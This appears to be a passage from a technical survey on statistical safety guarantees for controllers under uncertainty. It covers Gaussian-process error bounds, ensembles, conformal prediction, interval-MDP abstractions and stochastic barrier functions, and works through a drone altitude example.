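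The kernel determines how far a measurement reaches. Take a common kernel in which the correlation falls off like a bell curve, and a prior standard deviation of 10 cm for g at each height. Suppose the engineer knows g exactly at 0.3 m and has no other data. The standard deviation at 0.9 m then depends on the assumed length scale, the distance over which g changes noticeably:

| Assumed length scale | Standard deviation of g at 0.9 m |
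|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 10 cm |
| 1 m | 5.5 cm |
| 2 m | 2.9 cm |

The data are the same in all three rows. The increase in confidence comes entirely from the assumption that g is smooth.

An error bound for a Gaussian process has the form

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for all x, with confidence 1−δ

One justification assumes that g is a random draw from the prior. Engineers who find this hard to defend can use a different theorem, which treats g as fixed. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) explains that this theorem holds even if an adversary chooses g, as long as the RKHS norm of g is at most a known number B. The RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the set of functions that the kernel can build. The norm measures how complicated a function is relative to the kernel, so sharp bends and narrow spikes make it large. The theorem also requires sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails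 are no heavier than those of a Gaussian, and the strong gusts in real wind records make this assumption doubtful.

The factor β grows with B, which we cannot determine from data. Suppose g is nearly flat except for a narrow spike at 0.72 m, and none of the recorded heights falls on the spike. The recordings would then be the same as for a flat function with a small norm. The smallest norm of any function that fits the data is a lower bound on the norm of g, but the data give no upper bound because g could always have a spike between the measurements.

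This matters for SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes controllers on real hardware. It tests settings one at a time, and only those that the Gaussian-process bound classifies as safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the need for a known B "a severe limitation" and concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice while their safety depends on knowing B.

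Practitioners often avoid the problem by setting β to a convenient value such as 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tests this heuristic on randomly generated functions with a known norm and finds some that leave the resulting error band. In its SafeOpt experiment, 2,862 of 10,000 runs violated the safety limit. This rate depends on the chosen functions, but the result shows that a plausible band can fail often even when the kernel is correct.

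Choosing a very large B is safe but may leave nothing to test. *PACSBO* (2024) therefore proposes estimating the norm from data, separately in different regions, so that the algorithm can explore more widely where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops an algorithm with statistical guarantees for such an estimate and applies it to simulators and a real inverted pendulum. The argument about spikes still applies, so a guarantee from finite data has to exclude unseen spikes or treat them as improbable. It therefore replaces a known B with an assumption about which functions are likely, which helps the engineer if that assumption is easier to defend than a value of B.

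### Bayesian neural networks and ensembles

Exact Gaussian-process calculations become slow with large data sets, so engineers often use neural networks instead. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Engineers can estimate the epistemic uncertainty by sampling many sets of weights from the posterior and comparing their predictions, as with the posterior for θ.

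The resulting bound holds with the stated posterior probability if the prior over weights is right and the posterior is exact. Both conditions are doubtful. An engineer can compare a prior for a drone's mass with manufacturing records, but there are no such records for the weights. The exact posterior requires too much computation for networks of useful size, so software approximates it. One common approximation treats the weights as independent. If two weights have a correlation of 0.95 in the true Gaussian posterior, the standard version of this approximation gives each a standard deviation less than a third of the true value.

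An ensemble is a simpler substitute. The engineer trains several networks for the same task from different random starting weights, often on different samples of the data. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variance represents process noise, and the disagreement between the means represents epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict the drone's next height. From 0.2 m, they predict 15, 16, 16, 16 and 17 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.6 cm. From 0.9 m, where they have no data, they predict 50, 60, 72, 80 and 98 cm, with a standard deviation of 17 cm. The engineer would be right to distrust the predictions from 0.9 m.

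However, no theorem guarantees that the true value lies within the range of the predictions. The networks do not provide independent evidence, because they share an architecture, a training method and most of their data. Close agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if networks that extrapolate wrongly would also tend to disagree.

### Confidence where there are no data

A model's predictions beyond its data depend on its assumptions, so a confident prediction there may reflect only those assumptions. The error can be large. For example, suppose turbulence pushes the drone up by an extra 15 cm per second whenever it is more than 0.6 m too high, and θ is otherwise zero. In at least 98% of 100-second flights that start at the correct height, the drone never gets that high, so the log contains no trace of the turbulence.

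The engineer estimates θ as zero with a standard error of 1 cm per second, and the constant-offset model applies this value at every height. From 0.9 m, the model gives a 0.26% chance of leaving the band in the next second, but the true chance is 9.7%. A log of 10,000 seconds would reduce the standard error to 1 mm per second. If the drone still never rose above 0.6 m, the prediction for 0.9 m would be just as wrong, but its stated uncertainty would be smaller. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, the method behind such posteriors, is overconfident if the engineer has chosen the wrong functions for the model.

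Flexible models reduce this risk but do not remove it. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 2 m would also extend the calm behaviour near the centre to 0.9 m. The predictions of five networks could all flatten out in the same way beyond their data. A controller that searches for good actions increases the risk because it tends to steer towards states where the model wrongly predicts a good outcome, a problem called model exploitation.

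### A safety filter for neural-network models

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* by keeping the system where the ensemble's predictions agree. Their filter, UPSi, sits between the system and a controller that is still learning by trial and error. When the controller proposes an action, the filter searches for the closest action that can begin a safe plan and applies it instead.

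A plan counts as safe if all the states it could lead to stay within the limits and end in a region where a known controller can hold the system. UPSi represents these states as an ellipsoid around the predicted path. At each step, the ellipsoid grows to account for process noise and for the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics as linear.

The plan must also stay inside a "certain set". For one state variable, its definition is

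process-noise variance / (process-noise variance + disagreement variance) ≥ ξ

With several variables, the filter uses an average. In the drone example, the gusts have a variance of 100 cm². The ratio is 0.996 for the prediction from 0.2 m and 0.27 for the one from 0.9 m, so with a threshold ξ of 0.9 the filter could use only the first. Since the measure is relative, the filter tolerates larger model errors in a noisier system. At the same threshold, it allows a disagreement of 3.3 cm when the gusts are 10 cm, and 10 cm when they are 30 cm.

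Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every reachable state if the noise is bounded and the dynamics are smooth with known constants. They also assume that, inside the certain set, the ensemble has negligible bias and does not underestimate the noise. The guarantee depends mainly on these two assumptions, because they imply that networks that agree are also accurate. An unseen change in the dynamics that all the networks miss would violate the assumptions without lowering the ratio.

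The results were consistent with the theorem in a simulation of a cart that balances a pole. An ensemble of five networks, trained on 30,000 runs, produced ellipsoids that contained all 100,000 test trajectories. Frauenknecht and colleagues supplied the correct constants for this test.

They then compared a simplified filter with an earlier one, XMPSC, which also uses ensembles but does not exclude uncertain regions. The simplified version drops the allowance for curvature and checks certainty only along the central path. It also permits violations of the constraints at a high penalty. The paper says plainly that these changes break the formal guarantees. It reports fewer safety violations during training than with XMPSC, especially for the cart and a simulated drone, and about the same task performance. The filter also failed less often to find a plan:

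| During training | UPSi | XMPSC |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without a plan, pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% |
| Steps without a plan, cart and pole | 0.75% | 7.15% |
| Steps without a plan, drone | 0.42% | 0.65% |
| Time to compute one drone action | 10 to 26 s | 5 to 37 s |

The computation is too slow for use on a real drone for now. The settings for the simulated drone also fall far short of what a guarantee would need, since its ellipsoids correspond to a probability of only 40% under the model's own Gaussian noise. The experiments support avoiding uncertain regions, but an engineer could not derive a failure bound from them.

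### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives an error bound for any model, including a neural network, without assumptions about the model's accuracy. It needs calibration cases that were not used in training. For the drone, each case could be a whole one-minute flight, scored by the largest difference between predicted and actual height.

Suppose the engineer has n calibration flights and wants a band that holds in a share 1−α of new flights. The engineer sorts the n scores and takes the one at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, as the width q of the band. The guarantee is

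P(score of the next flight ≤ q) ≥ 1−α

This result requires the calibration flights and the next flight to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent flights under the same conditions satisfy this. The next score is then equally likely to take any rank among all n+1 scores, and the result follows by counting ranks. With 99 flights and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. With fewer than 99 flights, no finite band reaches a 99% target.

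The seconds within one flight are not exchangeable, since a drone that is too high now will probably still be too high one second later. Each flight therefore contributes a single score, and 99 minutes of flying yield 99 cases instead of 5,940.

The probability is taken over the random draw of both the calibration flights and the next flight, whereas a PAC guarantee gives a separate probability for each. The share of future flights within the band varies from one set of 99 calibration flights to another, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the engineer wants at least 90% coverage with 99% confidence, the band must use the 96th smallest score instead of the 90th.

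The guarantee is also an average over cases like those in the calibration data. If 90% of flights are in calm weather and 10% in storms, a band that holds in every calm flight and fails in every storm has valid 90% coverage but is useless for a flight in a storm. The engineer can calibrate separately for storms, which requires enough recorded storm flights, or for states near the edge of the band, where records are rarest.

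The band can become invalid if the engineer uses it to justify changing the controller. Suppose the engineer calibrates the band on cautious flights and then, trusting the result, lets the controller fly closer to the limit. The new flights reach heights that were rare in the calibration set, so they are not exchangeable with the old ones, and the 90% guarantee does not hold until the engineer recalibrates with the new controller.

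## Computing a guarantee with a finite model

Finite abstraction is one way to compute a lower bound on the safety probability from a range for θ and a record of gusts. The engineer replaces the continuous system with an interval MDP, finds the policy that performs best in the worst case, and translates that policy back to the real system. Badings and colleagues present their method as the first of this kind to handle random noise and uncertain parameters together when states and inputs are continuous. The method covers systems whose next state depends linearly on the current state and input for each value of the parameters.

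To illustrate the steps, suppose the altitude-holding drone's controller is no longer fixed and may order any climb or descent u of up to 60 cm in a second, so the next height is x + u + θ + w. The engineer knows that θ lies between −5 and 5 cm per second and has 20,000 independent recorded gusts. The gusts come from the usual Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the engineer does not know this.

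### Regions, targets and boxes

The engineer first divides the safe band into regions, in this example five of 40 cm each. Each region becomes one state of the interval MDP. A sixth state, which the system can never leave, represents all heights outside the band.

Each action is a target height, and in this example the targets are the centres of the five regions: −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 m. To carry out an action, the controller picks the input that would bring the drone exactly to the target if there were no wind and θ had its nominal value of zero. An action is available in a region only if such an input exists for every height in that region. The target at 0 m is available in the region between 0.2 and 0.6 m, because the drone never has to descend more than 0.6 m to reach it. It is not available in the top region, because a drone at 1 m would have to descend a metre. The lowest target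 available there is 0.4 m.

Next comes the error that the unknown parameter can cause. Badings and colleagues write the system as x(k+1) = A(θ)x(k) + B(θ)u(k) + w(k) and pick a nominal value θ̂. The difference between the real next state and the nominal one, apart from the noise, is

[A(θ) − A(θ̂)] x + [B(θ) − B(θ̂)] u

The engineer needs a set that contains this difference for every θ in the uncertainty set, every state in the region and every permitted input. For the altitude drone, the set is the range from −5 to 5 cm. For a drone of unknown mass, the set also depends on the thrust. If a step lasts one second, a force of 5 newtons adds 5 m/s to the speed of a 1 kg drone and 6.7 m/s to the speed of a 0.75 kg drone, so the difference reaches 1.7 m/s. Badings and colleagues show that checking the extreme parameter values, states and inputs is enough to find a set that contains every possible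 difference.

Each recorded gust now gives a box of possible next heights: the target, plus the gust, plus anything in the error set. The altitude drone's boxes are 10 cm wide. If a box lies wholly inside a region, that gust would take the drone there whatever the value of θ. If the box only overlaps the region, the gust might do so. Hence

P(box inside region) ≤ P(next state in region) ≤ P(box touches region)

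The engineer estimates the two outer probabilities by counting boxes. For the target 0, the average counts are as follows.

| Next region | Boxes inside | Boxes touching | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.2 m | 17,328 | 19,752 | 0.852 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 m | 124 | 1,336 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 to 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Outside the band | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |

(The regions below the centre have the same counts as those above it.)

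The bounds allow for the chance that the 20,000 gusts are unrepresentative. Badings and colleagues take the upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality and the lower bound from the scenario approach, a theory of decisions based on random samples. The lower bound is the probability p at which a count as high as the observed one would be very unlikely.

The robust recursion then gives a policy and a worst-case safety probability. In flight, the controller measures the height, finds its region, looks up that region's target and commands u = target − x. For systems with several state variables, the controller solves a small optimization problem at each step to find the input that brings the nominal next state closest to the centre of the target.

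### Why a coarse partition is still sound

Five regions divide the band coarsely, so the interval MDP does not distinguish a drone at 0.21 m from one at 0.59 m. The bound is still valid if every interval contains the true probabilities.

The real drone's safety probability cannot be lower than the worst case over the adversary's choices in the interval MDP, because the adversary can always copy the real drone. Suppose the drone is at 0.37 m and θ is 3 cm per second. It then has some exact probability of being in each region a second later. These probabilities lie within the intervals for its current region, because the boxes allow for every height in that region and every permitted θ. The adversary can therefore choose exactly these probabilities, and can do the same in each later second from whatever height the drone has reached.

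A coarser partition widens the intervals and gives the adversary more options. This lowers the bound, but the bound still holds. In Samari and colleagues' terms, the abstraction is sound but not complete, so the real system may have a good policy even if the engineer finds none for the finite model.

*Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) turns this argument into a general condition that also covers nonlinear systems. For every action in the finite model, the real controller must have an input that works for every value of the real parameter. An input works if, for each value, the adversary has a choice that leads to the matching regions with the same probabilities. If this holds for every pair of matching states, and the states in each pair are both safe or both unsafe, any policy for the finite model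 carries over to the real system with at least the same worst-case probability. The adversary may again pick a new parameter value at each step. Badings and Abate note that modelling a fixed unknown value instead would make the problem drastically harder to solve.

A finer partition can also help the controller. If the altitude drone could descend only 50 cm in a second, the controller could not use the target at 0.4 m for the top 40 cm region, because a drone at the region's upper edge could not reach that target. With 20 cm regions, a drone anywhere in the top region could reach a target at 0.5 m.

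### The price of confidence

The soundness argument requires all the intervals to be correct at once. As in the boiler example, Badings and colleagues use the union bound, dividing the permitted chance of error among the individual bounds.

The drone experiment has 480 regions. If there is one target per region, the interval MDP has up to 480 × 480 = 230,400 different intervals with two bounds each. For an overall confidence of 99%, each bound may be wrong with a probability δ of only 0.01/460,800, or about 2 in 100 million. With N = 20,000 samples, the Hoeffding margin for a single upper bound, √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)), is 0.011 for δ = 0.01 and 0.021 for this smaller δ. Because the margin depends on δ only through a logarithm, making δ 460,800 times smaller only about doubles the margin. If each starting region needs its own intervals because the error set depends on the starting region, there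 are up to 480 × 480 × 480 intervals, and the margin is still only 0.024.

A long horizon costs far more. The altitude drone has just 30 intervals, and its margin is 0.015. No recorded gust would carry the drone from the centre out of the band, yet Hoeffding's inequality adds the margin to a count of zero as well. The adversary can therefore make the drone fail with a probability of 1.5% every second. Over a minute, the guaranteed safety probability is

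(1 − 0.01475)⁶⁰ = 0.41

The real chance of leaving the band after aiming for the centre is about 10⁻²¹ per second. The finite model gives the same result for targets of 0 and 0.4 m, because no recorded gust carries the drone out of the band from either.

Clopper–Pearson bounds recover most of the loss by using the exact binomial distribution of the count. If an event never occurs in N samples, the upper bound on its probability is the p that solves (1 − p)^N = δ, which is about ln(1/δ)/N. This bound shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N.

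| Recorded gusts | Guarantee for one minute, Hoeffding | Guarantee for one minute, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 41% | 97.4% |
| 100,000 | 67% | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 88% | 99.95% |

To guarantee 99.9% for a minute, the engineer would need about 520,000 gusts with Clopper–Pearson bounds and 16 billion with Hoeffding's.

Treating the observed fractions as exact probabilities, without margins, can make the computed guarantee too high. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) compares controllers computed this way, from an ordinary MDP, with controllers computed from an interval MDP, which keeps the margins. The controllers have to fly a simulated aircraft through turbulence to a goal without hitting obstacles. In 10,000 simulated flights for each sample size, those from the ordinary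 MDP reached the goal much less often than the probability computed from the MDP, while those from the interval MDP always did at least as well as their bound.

### A drone of unknown mass

In their main experiment, Badings and colleagues consider a drone that moves along a line, with a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. It must reach a position of at least 8 m within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10 m/s. They divide positions from −10 to 14 m and speeds from −10 to 10 m/s into a 24-by-20 grid of regions, use 20,000 noise samples, and set the nominal mass to 1 kg. Merging nearly identical boxes into slightly larger ones leaves about 1,000 boxes to count, and the whole calculation takes around three seconds.

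They compare this controller with a baseline built by the same method but without the error set, which treats the mass as exactly 1 kg. For each starting state, they estimate the real success probability by simulation and check whether it is at least the bound from the interval MDP. With the mass at the limit of its range, the baseline's estimated probability fell below its bound for 6% of the starting states. The robust controller's never did, even for masses well outside the range. In the simulated runs the paper shows for a mass of 0.75 kg, the baseline left the safe set and the robust controller reached the goal.

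The 6% is a share of starting states, not a probability of failure. Badings and colleagues set the process noise to almost zero to isolate the effect of the mass, so this experiment provides little evidence of how well the method handles strong noise and an uncertain mass together. In a second version with two unknown parameters, the mass and a spring coefficient, the robust controller again met its bound throughout the permitted range, while the baseline did not.

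### The cost of dimension

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 regions per variable, it grows as follows.

| State variables | Regions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Height |
| 2 | 400 | Position and speed |
| 3 | 8,000 | Drug concentration in three parts of the body |
| 4 | 160,000 | A car's position, heading and speed |
| 6 | 64 million | Position and velocity in three dimensions |
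| 12 | 4 quadrillion | A drone's full motion, including tilt |

The three-variable example, also from Badings and colleagues, is an experiment on automated anaesthesia. They let three of the patient's parameters vary by 10% and used 8,000 regions. The method produced controllers that keep the concentrations safe for 20 steps of 20 seconds, except when the starting concentration in one compartment was too high.

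Using smaller regions takes much more computation for the same reason. Halving their width in every direction multiplies the number of regions by 4 with two state variables and by 4,096 with twelve.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this growth by splitting the system into parts. Badings and colleagues do so for a building with five rooms, each with its own radiator. The controller must keep every room between 18.5 and 23.5 °C for 15 steps of 20 minutes. Each radiator's heat output is uncertain, by ±10% according to the paper's main text and ±20% according to its appendix. The system has ten state variables, which are the temperatures of the five rooms and five radiators. The smallest partition in the experiment has 375 regions per room, so a joint model of all five rooms would need over 7 trillion regions.

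Badings and colleagues treat the heat from neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance. As long as all rooms stay within the permitted range, neighbouring temperatures differ by at most 5 °C, which limits the heat that flows between them. The engineer can then solve a separate problem for each room, with two state variables in each problem. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of rooms, whereas a joint model of two rooms ran out of memory even on the smallest partition.

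Analysing the rooms separately makes the guarantee weaker, because the analysis of each room has to allow for neighbours at the worst possible temperature in every step. The engineer also has to add up the rooms' failure bounds, since any room may be the first to leave the range. If each of the five rooms has a failure bound of 1%, the bound for the building is 5%.

Finer partitions gave better guarantees for the rooms, at a price:

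| Regions per room | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 25 | 0.1 million | 6 s |
| 35 × 45 | 2.9 million | 30 s |
| 70 × 100 | 82 million | 8 min |

The finest model had 52 million transitions and took 5 minutes when the radiator output was known exactly. The uncertain parameter makes each box larger, so each box touches more regions.

Badings and Abate found the same effect in a simulated car with four state variables and 320,000 regions. The car's steering sensitivity and drag coefficient each lay between 0.8 and 0.9. The noise was Gaussian with a known variance, so they could calculate the intervals without samples. Uncertainty about the two parameters raised the number of transitions from 205 million to 354 million but lowered the guarantee only from 0.996 to 0.995. But when they widened both ranges to between 0.7 and 1.0, the interval MDP became too pessimistic to be useful.

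All 10,000 simulated drives succeeded, whether the parameters were known or uncertain. The simulations set both parameters to 0.85, the middle of the range, so they do not test the bound where it matters most.

### Systems known only through a simulator

The method described so far needs equations for the system. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) presents an algorithm that works from a black-box simulation instead, and *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool for the same purpose. The user supplies a simulator that can start from any state and a Lipschitz constant L. Under the same input and noise, two states a distance d apart must lead to next states at most L·d apart.

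The constant L lets DARSY generalize from one starting state to a whole region. DARSY draws a box around each simulated next state, with a radius of L times the distance from the sampled starting state to the farthest point of its region. For the altitude drone with its original controller, L is 0.8, so a sample from the middle of a region 40 cm across gets a radius of 16 cm. DARSY then counts boxes as before and uses Clopper–Pearson bounds.

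Regions that no sample reaches cause a further problem, since each still gets a small positive upper bound. With 20,000 samples and δ = 2 in 100 million, this bound is 0.09%. The adversary can then move about 9% of the probability into a hundred such regions. DARSY reduces the loss in two ways:

- A first batch of samples selects the regions that the system is likely to reach. A second, independent batch gives the intervals for those regions, and the tool counts any transition elsewhere as a failure.
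- The tool can also compute an interval for a block of neighbouring regions. If the hundred regions form one block, the adversary can move only 0.09% into all of them together.

The blocks also help when a box crosses the border between two regions, because it may still lie wholly inside one block. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) go further with models that assign a fixed probability to a group of regions and let the adversary choose freely within the group. They prove that such models give tighter guarantees than interval MDPs for the same partition and can be solved without linear programming.

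A guarantee from DARSY applies to the simulator and depends on a correct value of L. As with the norm bound B for Gaussian processes, samples alone cannot confirm L, so the engineer has to derive it from physical knowledge or make further assumptions about smoothness.

The tool treats everything that varies between samples as independent noise, so unknown parameters need care. If the simulator draws a new mass for every simulated transition, the result applies to a drone whose mass changes at random every second, which is the same mistake as redrawing the altitude drone's θ every second. If the simulator keeps the mass fixed, the guarantee covers only that mass, and the engineer needs a further argument for the rest of the range.

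### One abstract model for a whole family

*Bayesian Formal Synthesis of Unknown Systems via Robust Simulation Relations* (Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues, 2023) calls the results of interval MDPs inconsistent and overly conservative because these models treat the parameter uncertainty in each state as independent, a problem illustrated by the delivery drone example.

An alternative method first uses Bayesian regression to find a set that contains the true parameters with a stated confidence. The engineer then chooses one abstract model with no unknown parameters and proves that it stays close to every model whose parameters lie in the set. This relationship, called a simulation relation, yields a single controller that works without knowledge of the true parameters, and a safety bound that holds for every parameter value in the set.

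The altitude drone with its original controller gives a simple example. Let the abstract drone have no offset, and let it meet the same gusts as the real one:

real drone: x(k+1) = 0.8 x(k) + θ + w(k)

abstract drone: z(k+1) = 0.8 z(k) + w(k)

Subtracting the two drones' equations removes the wind. If the drones start together, the gap between them comes only from the offset and never exceeds 5|θ|, which is at most 25 cm for θ between −5 and 5 cm per second. The real drone is therefore safe whenever the abstract one stays within 75 cm of the correct height. The probability that the abstract drone is outside that band at a given second is at most 7 in a million. Over a minute, this gives a failure bound of 0.04% that holds for every θ in the range and requires analysing only one model.

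The two drones can meet different gusts. If θ is 1 cm per second, the engineer can pair each real gust with an abstract gust that is 1 cm stronger, which keeps the heights equal. However, both gusts must keep their original Gaussian distribution, so this pairing can cover only 96% of the probability. The other 4% counts as a possible failure every second. Schön and colleagues describe such incomplete pairings with "sub-probability measures", whose total may be less than 1. The engineer can accept a gap between the models, a loss of probability at each step, or some of both.

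This approach can also reduce the computation needed for high-dimensional systems, because the abstract model may have fewer state variables than the real system. Schön and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a linear, a nonlinear and a high-dimensional system. Their theory for nonlinear systems assumes additive Gaussian noise, whereas the method with recorded gusts works for any noise distribution that stays the same over time. The engineer also has to find an abstract model close enough to the whole family. For the altitude drone with θ between −20 and 20 cm per second, the gap could reach a metre. The narrower band would then vanish, and the comparison using identical gusts would give no guarantee.

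## Computing a guarantee with a certificate function

A finite model divides the state space into regions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A certificate function gives every state a number, a kind of danger score, without dividing the space into regions. A limit on the score's average growth yields a bound on the probability of failure. For systems with random dynamics, engineers call such a function a stochastic barrier function. Casablanca and colleagues trace the bound to a 1967 book by Harold Kushner.

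### The bound and its proof

Fix a controller and a value of θ. A stochastic barrier function B meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every state;
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state;
- E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) + c in every safe state x, for some constant c ≥ 0.

If the run starts in a state where B is at most η, then

P(failure within T steps) ≤ η + cT

The proof uses supermartingales. A supermartingale is a sequence of random numbers whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never more than the present value. An example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. Ville's inequality says that if a supermartingale M is never negative, then for any a > 0

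P(M(k) ≥ a for some k) ≤ M(0) / a

To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as she has a coins, and let p be the probability that this happens. She never has a negative number of coins, so her average final holding is at least p × a. This average cannot exceed the M(0) coins she started with, so p is at most M(0)/a.

The score B is not quite a supermartingale, because it may grow by c at each step. Adding an allowance for future growth fixes this:

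M(k) = B(x(k)) + c(T − k)

At each step, B grows by at most c on average and the allowance shrinks by exactly c, so M does not increase on average. M starts at no more than η + cT and is at least 1 whenever the system is in an unsafe state. If we stop the process at the first failure, Ville's inequality with a = 1 gives the bound.

For some functions, it is easier to limit expected growth by a factor. If E[B(next state)] ≤ αB(x) in every safe state, with α ≥ 1, the same argument applied to M(k) = αᵀ⁻ᵏ B(x(k)) bounds the failure probability by αᵀ B(x(0)).

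### Two certificates for the drone

The altitude-holding drone starts at the correct height with θ = 0 and flies for 10 seconds. The simplest candidate is B = x², which is never negative and reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the safe band. Its expected value after one second is 0.64x² + 0.01, so B grows by at most c = 0.01 per second in expectation. Since B(0) = 0, the probability of failure is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.10.

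A steeper function does far better. For B = exp(18(x² − 1)), the formula for the average of such an exponential under Gaussian noise gives

E[B(next state)] = 1.25 B(x)

at every height. The function starts at e⁻¹⁸, so the bound is 1.25¹⁰ × e⁻¹⁸, or about 1.4 in 10 million. The number 18 is the largest coefficient for which the growth factor does not increase with height.

These bounds are hard to check by simulation, because even a billion simulated flights would produce only a few failures. But the height errors are Gaussian, and adding up their tail probabilities gives a true failure probability of about 6 in a billion. The exponential certificate overstates this probability by a factor of about 25, and the certificate x² overstates it by a factor of about 18 million.

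The two certificates are conservative for different reasons. Like Chebyshev's inequality, the bound from x² uses only the mean and variance of the gusts. Suppose the air is still except that, with probability 1% each second, a gust throws the drone 1 m up or down. These gusts also have mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the drone fails within 10 seconds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%, so no certificate that uses only the mean and variance could give a bound below 9.6%. An engineer who cannot justify assuming Gaussian tails has to accept a bound of roughly 10%.

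The exponential certificate uses the Gaussian shape, but Ville's inequality makes its bound less accurate. The inequality is exact only if M ends at 0 in every safe run and at 1 in every failed one. Here a drone still inside the band after 10 seconds has a small positive score, and one that overshoots the edge has a score above 1. If flights continue after a failure, almost half of the average score at the tenth second comes from drones inside the band.

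If B may change with time, the probability of failing in the remaining steps is a perfect certificate, but computing that function is the problem the engineer wanted to avoid.

### Longer flights and automatic search

A growth factor of 1.25 per second gives a useful bound over 10 seconds but not over much longer flights. After 81 seconds, the exponential certificate's bound on the failure probability exceeds 1 and is no longer informative. For longer flights, it works better to limit the amount by which the certificate grows each second instead of the factor. The slightly flatter function exp(16(x² − 1)) grows by at most 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ per second on average, which gives a bound of 0.024% for an hour. The true probability is at most 7 in a million. The choice of certificate therefore depends on the time horizon as well as the system.

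Few systems allow this kind of calculation by hand, but software can often search for a certificate. For B = x², the growth condition holds because

x² + 0.01 − (0.64x² + 0.01) = 0.36x² = (0.6x)²

and a square is never negative. Sum-of-squares programming looks for a polynomial B together with a proof of this type for each condition. The search becomes a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem for which good solvers exist. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients for two state variables and only 1,820 for twelve, where the earlier partition had 4 quadrillion regions. If the search fails, however, the engineer learns little about the system, since a polynomial of higher degree might have worked.

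### One certificate for every offset

Now suppose the engineer knows only that θ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 m per second. They require the growth condition to hold for every θ in this range, so the resulting bound holds for all these values.

The steep certificate fails this test. At the edge of the band, an offset of 0.1 multiplies the expected value of exp(18(x² − 1)) by about 150 in one second. A flatter function, B = exp(7(x² − 1)), copes better. Its largest growth factor is 1.482, which occurs 36 cm from the correct height with the offset pushing outward. The failure bound for 10 seconds is

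1.482¹⁰ × e⁻⁷ = 0.047

A direct calculation for θ = 0.1 gives a failure probability of about 0.09%, so the bound is about 50 times too high. Much of the excess comes from applying the factor 1.482 to every second of the flight. With the same offset, the factor is only 1.17 at the correct height and 0.89 at 0.9 m, where the score shrinks on average.

| Certificate | Offset θ (m per second) | Bound for 10 seconds | Calculated failure probability |
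|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 10% | 6 in a billion |
| exp(18(x² − 1)) | 0 | 1.4 in 10 million | 6 in a billion |
| exp(7(x² − 1)) | −0.1 to 0.1 | 4.7% | 0.09% at θ = 0.1 |

The last certificate also covers an offset that changes every second, because the condition holds for every θ at every step. As with the robust recursion for interval MDPs, the resulting guarantee can be weaker than necessary if the real offset is constant.

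### A theorem that promised certain safety

The drone's certificates all leave some probability of failure. Clark, in the paper whose journal version appeared in 2021, claimed that control barrier functions could keep continuous-time systems safe with probability 1 for all time. Engineers use these functions to choose inputs while the system runs. At each moment, a computer looks for an input that satisfies an inequality. The inequality is linear in the input, so the search is fast enough for embedded hardware.

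Let h(x) be positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. In Clark's "zero" type of control barrier function, every state inside the safe set must have an input for which

expected rate of change of h ≥ −h

Without noise, this condition guarantees safety because h can shrink no faster than e⁻ᵗ and so never reaches zero. Noise can still push the system out of the safe region, because the condition then limits only the average change in h.

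So and colleagues, including Clark himself, refuted the theorem with a counterexample. It is Brownian motion with no control, dx = dW, where x ≥ 0 is safe and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −x for every positive x, so the theorem's condition holds. Yet a path that starts at 0 has a 50% chance of being negative at any given later time. A path that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of reaching zero within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100.

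The theorem would also have certified the drone, even though Gaussian gusts are certain to push it out of the band eventually. In the theorem's continuous-time version with θ = 0 and h = 1 − x², the expected rate of change of h is 0.446x² − 0.012, which is above −h throughout the band. For any h that never exceeds 1, this inequality alone guarantees only that the system survives for time T with probability at least h(x(0)) e⁻ᵀ. For a drone that starts at the correct height and flies for 10 seconds, this lower bound is 0.005%.

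The mistake was in an induction. Clark's proof considers the successive times at which h crosses a fixed low level, alternately downward and upward. It constructs a second process that should stay below h and shows that if this process does so up to one crossing, it also does so up to the next. This proves the bound up to any given crossing, but it covers all later times only if the crossing times grow without limit.

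For Brownian motion they do not. Once a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval immediately afterwards, however short. For their counterexample, So and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, all the crossings in Clark's list happen at the same instant. The induction therefore never gets past that instant, even after infinitely many steps.

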